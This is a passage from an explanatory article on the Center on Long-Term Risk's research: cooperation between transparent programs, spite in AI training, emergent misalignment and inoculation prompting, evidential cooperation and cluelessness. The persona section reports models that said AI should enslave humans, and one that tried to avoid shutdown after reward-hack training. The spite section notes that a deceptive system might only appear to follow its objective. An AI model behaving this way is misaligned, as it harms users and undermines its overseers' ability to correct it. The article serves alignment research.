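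Their main theorem generalises this by showing that the programs can sustain in equilibrium any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others punished it while hiding their information from it. This includes every Pareto-optimal outcome that meets the minimum, and no outcome below the minimum can be an equilibrium. So private information need not cause conflict between perfectly transparent agents.

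Programs that examine each other could get stuck in a loop, with each waiting for the other's output. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared source of randomness so that they all do so at the same time. Cheaters can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, the theorem limits their average gain to about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

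The demanding assumptions are that no player can fake a disclosure, all players start from the same probabilities, and each can verify that the code it has read is the code that will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present-day AI system or human institution has these abilities. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box where they can read each other but report only what the programs agreed to reveal. Even then, neural networks trained by different companies may not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same practical objection to methods that require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

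The theorem also does not determine which of the many possible outcomes the players will aim for, so normative disagreement can still cause conflict. CLR's later work on renegotiation between programs addressed that problem.

### Where a taste for conflict might come from

The research on mutual transparency is about agents that would prefer to avoid conflict. Clifton's group also wanted to know how AI systems could come to value harming others, and whether developers could prevent this by shaping the systems' values in coarse ways, for example by rewarding an agent for its own score rather than for beating others.

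Even mild spite makes bargaining harder. In the earlier example of a dispute over a resource worth 100, a fight was worth 30 to each side. If both sides also count each unit the other gets as half a unit lost, a fight is worth 15 to each, and neither will accept less than about 43 of the 100. The range of splits that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 40 units to about 13.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, which CLR researchers presented in 2022, is about how preferences for helping or harming others could evolve. In earlier models, evolution could favour agents with these preferences, but only because the models restricted the strategies agents could use. Without the restriction, the result can disappear. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argued that the result returns if agents are penalised for using complicated strategies. They meant their model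 to help explain human preferences such as altruism, so it applies to AI training only by analogy.

In 2023 the group turned to AI directly. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, defined a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. They described four ways in which training could produce one:

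- Opponents may give in more readily to an agent that seems willing to pay a high price to hurt them.
- If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, lowering the others' scores works as well as raising its own.
- An agent that learns from people may pick up their habit of retaliating when it does no good.
- A useful tendency to punish cheating may generalise badly. If a threat is so severe that nobody ever cheats in training, the agent never carries it out, and training never corrects its severity.

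To make spite less likely, developers could judge agents by their absolute scores, replace some zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vengeful examples out of human data. Macé and colleagues also wanted tests for spite, which are hard to design because a good agent should sometimes punish others too.

A less spiteful AI might also be easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues expected this effect to be small because opponents may not notice the change. They judged reducing spite to be only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". Exploitation also matters less if the AI is misaligned, because people then have less reason to want it to win.

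But the idea is also least certain to work in misaligned systems. If early training has a lasting influence on an AI system's goals, developers would have to predict which rough motives it will learn first and how these will develop into its final goals. If early training has little lasting influence, they would have to rely on the final training objective to remove the spite, and a deceptive system might only appear to follow that objective. Macé and colleagues were not confident that either approach would work. They continued because alignment research had not ruled the idea out and some of the measures seemed to require few resources.

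CLR began testing the idea on language models in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Taylor £74,344 to study whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning (training by reward) if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. CLR then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful in other situations. In its review of 2025, CLR described this work as unpublished.

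Outside research offers some evidence that training of this general kind can change how a model treats others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models start out fairly cooperative, but that ordinary reinforcement learning with other agents makes them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. A training method that accounts for how opponents learn counteracted this. Opportunism differs from spite, though, because an opportunist hurts others only when it gains by doing so.

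### From testing language models to shaping their personas

In the plans for 2022, Clifton's group gave language models half a line, saying it would explore "possibilities for Cooperative AI research using large language models". By the end of that year, work on these models was one of its main projects. The group was building a dataset to test how models behave in situations that call for cooperation, and developing methods to generate such tests automatically. It also wanted to be able to tell when a model had become capable enough to take part in a catastrophic conflict.

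In 2023 the group did exploratory tests on GPT-4 and Claude. With outside collaborators, it also developed Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy designed to be better suited to research on cooperation. Clifton was unsure how much the group could learn from these models about the more powerful systems CLR worried about, but he thought the practice would be useful. In 2024 Taylor wrote a research agenda on measurement, which CLR now marks as superseded.

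Its replacement is about personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to appear together in a model. The change followed a surprising result that CLR staff helped produce. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code for users without saying it was insecure. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Some answered that AI should enslave humans. In later tests, up to 50% of some models' answers were misaligned.

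Training data that looks less harmful can also have this effect. Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, trained models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the scoring of small tasks such as writing poetry. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on one narrow behaviour can evidently change many others. This makes it more plausible that a few bad incentives could produce a spiteful system, but also makes the effects of coarse interventions harder to predict.

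CLR also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when people use the model. The instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In a simple test, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

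This is the closest these plans came to producing a technique that developers can use. CLR reports that Anthropic found it effective against the misalignment that reward hacking causes. However, CLR's researchers found in 2026 that a model may learn to show a trait only when the training prompt is present, which can make the method look more selective than it is. Prompts that resemble the training instruction can also bring the unwanted trait back.

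The work on personas has had a much bigger audience than the 2022 posts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed it up. It is also further from the original question, because the experiments are mostly about the character of a single model rather than bargaining between two. The connection is CLR's view that malicious personas are an especially dangerous kind of alignment failure. CLR says its agenda covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

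The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that CLR decided in mid-2026 to concentrate specifically on malevolent personas and that a revised agenda would follow. Malevolence is therefore a main research subject at CLR again, now in AI models rather than dictators.

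## Cooperation without contact, and acting under deep uncertainty

The bargains described so far involve agents who can meet, threaten or inspect each other. Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL) concerns cooperation between agents too far apart for even light to travel between them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) set out the idea under the name multiverse-wide superrationality.

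He started from a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering D gives you $5. Whatever the others do, you are $5 better off with D. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. Hofstadter writes in the letter that he picked the players because they reason alike, so if you answer C, you can expect more of the others to answer C than if you answer D.

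### From a letter game to the universe

Oesterheld thought that people on Earth rarely resemble each other closely enough for this to matter, and usually have better evidence about what others will do. But a very large universe would probably contain some agents who think about such choices as we do, and whose decisions we can't observe. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, list three ways the universe could be large enough: space may be infinite, our universe may be one of many, or quantum mechanics may imply many branches of reality. They disagree about whether a finite universe without any of these would be large enough.

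The argument also depends on a decision theory that takes correlation into account. Under causal decision theory, you weigh only what your action causes. Under evidential decision theory, you weigh everything you should expect given that you take the action, including things it indicates but doesn't cause. The two theories differ most clearly when you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Your choice doesn't affect the copy's choice, so you should defect according to causal decision theory. But the copy will do whatever you do, so under evidential decision theory you should cooperate.

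Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and Oesterheld acknowledged that specialists in decision theory lean towards the causal side. In a standard objection to the evidential theory, a medical condition causes both a liking for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the condition. Its defenders reply that your desire to smoke already provides this evidence, so smoking adds none. In their companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred cite an argument that even a modest credence in the evidential theory should guide your actions, because far more is at stake if it is true. They are uncomfortable with relying on this argument if you find the theory absurd.

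Finally, both sides must have something to gain. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy and interesting society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world full of interesting things could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Both get more of what they value if each helps the other. This only works if they care about what happens in places they can never reach, and can roughly guess what the agents there want.

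The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Serving only your own values gives you 3. A compromise gives 2 to you and 2 to a distant agent, who faces the same choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent compromises if you do, and *q* the probability that it compromises if you don't. An evidential reasoner compares

2 + 2*p* with 3 + 2*q*,

and compromises only if *p* − *q* is greater than one half. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, compromising is worth 3.8 and refusing 3.4. A causal reasoner holds that nothing you do affects the other agent, uses the same probability on both sides, and always finds that compromising costs 1.

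Agents can cooperate without finding the particular agent who can return the favour. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A has a reason to help B, because doing so is evidence that C will help A.

### The questions for 2022

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans, Cooper asked whether ECL should significantly change which causes people prioritise, and how much the answer depends on the decision theory and on what the world is like. She also asked how important acausal interactions, which involve no causal contact, are for reducing s-risks. The answer would help CLR choose between improving acausal cooperation and improving ordinary cooperation.

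Kokotajlo asked how likely future agents are to practise ECL by default. If powerful civilisations generally do, they will presumably avoid causing suffering that their distant partners object to, and the main sources of s-risk may differ from those CLR had assumed. There would also be less reason to promote ECL.

Little of this work reached the public directly, because Kokotajlo soon left and both he and Cooper had a backlog of unwritten ideas. At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk still named ECL as one of its three research programmes. Its *Overview* page on ECL lists work from 2017 and 2018, nothing from 2019 to 2022, and a burst of publications in 2023.

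Some of these bear on Cooper's first question. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* collects every practical consequence he considered plausibly important. He also estimated that ECL multiplies the value of work on AI systems that benefit other value systems by 1.5 to 10. Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ reports this figure and two others. Oesterheld thought that acting on ECL was worth about as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that learning what ECL recommends, how seriously to take it and whether anyone could implement it would be worth 5–10% as much as learning all the answers about alignment. He later thought some of the numbers behind this guess were too low.

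These personal estimates vary a lot, but they generally support AI systems, including misaligned ones, that treat other values generously. ECL also counts against campaigning for one's own moral views, which is awkward for a group founded on a particular concern with suffering. Campaigning for your views is evidence that distant agents campaign for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

### What a compromise would look like

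Agents who accept ECL still need to know which compromise to aim for, and they can't discuss it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly what the others want or can do. Treutlein had done most of the work in 2018, as he explains in *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, so it did not come out of the 2022 plans.

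To reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, all cooperators have to maximise the same weighted sum of their values. One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's values on a common scale, for example by equalising how much they vary. Treutlein showed that this can leave some agents worse off than without cooperation. He preferred the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Distant agents might also settle on this solution independently.

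That solution depends on what "without a deal" means, and the natural reading is that everyone serves their own values. But in ordinary bargaining a party can improve its position by threatening to do something worse, and Treutlein couldn't rule out that a similar logic applies to ECL, although nobody can make an explicit threat. He also found cases in which some cooperators would do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller one. A stable compromise always exists under some assumptions but may not under others, because two agents who cooperate can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

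Treutlein used dependency equilibria to study whether evidential reasoners could sustain a compromise. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. He proved that every outcome that leaves all players at least as well off as ordinary self-interested play is such an equilibrium. These outcomes include the Nash bargaining solution and many other compromises, so the proof shows that cooperation is possible but not that agents will converge on the same compromise.

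The size of the gains depends on how likely you think other agents are to have different values. If you are certain they all share yours, there is nobody to trade with. In the illustration above, if everyone compromises together, you gain 2 from each agent with other values and lose 1 from each agent with your own. With many agents, you gain overall only if more than a third of them have other values.

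Treutlein also considered agents who can divide their resources between two sets of values, with diminishing returns. The table shows the case where the benefit grows with the square root of the resources and the two groups are in symmetrical positions. The gain is relative to everyone serving only their own values.

| Chance that another agent has the other values | Share of resources each agent gives to the other values | Gain from trade |
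| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gains shrink quickly because you expect fewer agents to help you and each gives less. If returns diminish faster, as logarithmic returns do, the first resources spent on neglected values achieve more, so the gains shrink less.

### Do we resemble those who disagree with us?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He had made this case by 2024, though CLR dates the essay to December 2025. If he is right, your decision to compromise is little evidence about the agents you could trade with. If *p* in the example falls to 0.35 and *q* is 0.30, then *p* − *q* is only 0.05, compromising is worth 2.7, and refusing is worth 3.6.

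Jim Buhler defended a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). He argues that, for their choices to correlate, two agents who share a decision theory must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. People's conclusions can shift with their mood or with who presents an argument, so even two versions of the same person on different days may not match. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they share an ancestor, not because they evolved separately towards the same form. Buhler thinks close similarity between minds is much the same, so the agents you correlate with will mostly have your values or values you can't predict.

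Weak correlations do add up across enormous numbers of agents, but that doesn't answer the objection. Suppose there are equally many agents with your values and with other values, and so many of both that your own payoff hardly matters. If you compromise, the probability that each agent with other values does so rises by *d*, and you gain 2 for each one that switches. For each agent with your values, the probability rises by *s*, and you lose 1 for each one that switches. Compromising is worthwhile only if 2*d* is greater than *s*, however many agents there are. A *d* of 0.001 is enough if *s* is also 0.001, but a *d* of 0.05 is too little if *s* is 0.6.

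Nguyen and Aldred reach the same conclusion with a different model, and call the ratio "highly contested". They expect good reasoning to converge to some extent, either because there is a correct way to reason or because successful agents think in similarly effective ways. If so, agents with very different values may still arrive at ECL through the same reasoning. Nguyen thinks the ratio is high enough to make ECL worthwhile but does not derive a figure.

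In another reply, they suggest that although distant agents have completely different options, everyone faces the same abstract choice of whether to commit to helping the agents they cooperate with through ECL. A commenter on the FAQ doubted that people can make such a commitment. You may sincerely intend to help other values today, but your future self will decide in a concrete situation, and that decision may correlate only with those of agents in similar situations. An AI system that can bind its successors would have less trouble with this than a person.

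The objection is strongest against people who want to change their own priorities now, and weaker against ensuring that future AI systems can consider the question properly, since those systems may understand decision theory and their own correlations much better. But knowing more can also destroy the correlation. If a superintelligence already knows what you chose, your choice is no longer evidence about anything the superintelligence is uncertain of, and it may have no reason to cooperate with you.

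By 2025 some of the practical work had moved towards preventing AI systems from making mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents predict each other and each helps only if the other does. ECL instead relies directly on the agents' similarity. *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal for a team that would be based partly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources by handling such interactions badly. The team would first focus on how AI systems respond to requests where decision theory matters, and it hopes to apply its measures in the training of leading models.

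According to the proposal, this is urgent because early training may determine which decision theory later systems adopt. This argument assumes that advanced systems won't all arrive at the right view by default, which is one answer to Kokotajlo's question. One commenter on the FAQ preferred to make AI systems good at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they do anything irreversible. Nguyen largely agreed and was not very excited about the existing ideas for interventions. ECL itself is no longer one of CLR's research priorities.

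### When the probabilities run out

Treutlein notes that promoting ECL might worsen other risks from advanced AI, and Nguyen and Aldred add that it could take effort away from alignment. CLR also worried more broadly that its work might backfire, so in 2021 some of its staff studied decision-making under deep uncertainty, where no single set of probabilities seems justified.

Suppose, as another invented example, that a measure to make AI systems more cooperative prevents 100 units of suffering if it works and causes 50 if it backfires. If the chance of success is 60%, the measure prevents 40 units on average. If the chance is 20%, it adds 20. If the evidence only narrows the chance to somewhere between 20% and 60%, the measure is better than doing nothing at some of the probabilities in that range and worse at others, so the two options can't be ranked.

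This differs from a tie, where any small bonus would make one option better. Here, adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit only moves the range from between −20 and 40 to between −19 and 41, so the options remain unranked. Nothing in the evidence favours using the midpoint of 40%, which would make the measure worth 10.

A small chance of enormous effects can cause this problem even in choices that otherwise look easy. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, the EA Forum copy of Nguyen and Aldred's piece, imagines someone who is 90% sure that acausal influence doesn't exist. If it doesn't, some action has an expected value of 10^20. If it does, the expected value could be anything from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51. The action's overall expected value then ranges from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50, and the 10^20 from the likelier case makes almost no difference.

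Nguyen and Aldred reply that cluelessness is no worse for ECL than for other causes, because if acausal effects exist, your actions have them whether or not you think about ECL. They are also reluctant to assume that such effects don't exist merely because this would make decisions easier. Their argument is a reason not to single out ECL, but it doesn't solve the problem for any cause.

"Winning isn't enough" (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) disputes the common reply that rationality is about winning and that whoever commits to definite probabilities will win more. To know which way of forming beliefs will win in the long run, you already need beliefs about the long-run consequences of each. You can rule out strategies certain to lose, but many incompatible beliefs and decision rules pass that test. A good record on short-term questions doesn't settle the matter either, because it may not carry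 over to the far future.

DiGiovanni has since argued that the problem goes beyond a temporary lack of evidence, because any finite agent has to lump together the possibilities it hasn't thought of and can never fully map the consequences of its actions. This is a reason to doubt CLR's hope that more research would resolve the uncertainty about its "non-robust" interventions. Such research may reveal new ways for an intervention to backfire as quickly as it rules out old ones.

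"Bracketing Cluelessness" (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, offers a way to choose anyway: set aside, or "bracket", the consequences you are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. Suppose a donation will relieve a known amount of suffering this year, but its effects over the next million years might be hugely good or hugely bad. You can't rank donating against keeping the money if you count all these effects, but if you bracket the distant ones, you should donate. Kollin and colleagues say that this favours near-term over long-term priorities, a striking conclusion from people who had spent years on CLR's long-term research.

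One objection to bracketing is that the consequences you set aside may matter far more than those you keep. The defence is that if you can't tell whether those consequences favour donating or keeping the money, they give you no reason to do either, while the suffering you can relieve this year does give you a reason to donate. This doesn't require assuming that the consequences you set aside are small or cancel out. A harder problem is how to divide the consequences. The known benefit counts if you separate this year's effects from later ones, but if you treat all the donation's effects as a single package, you are clueless about the whole package and have no basis for deciding.
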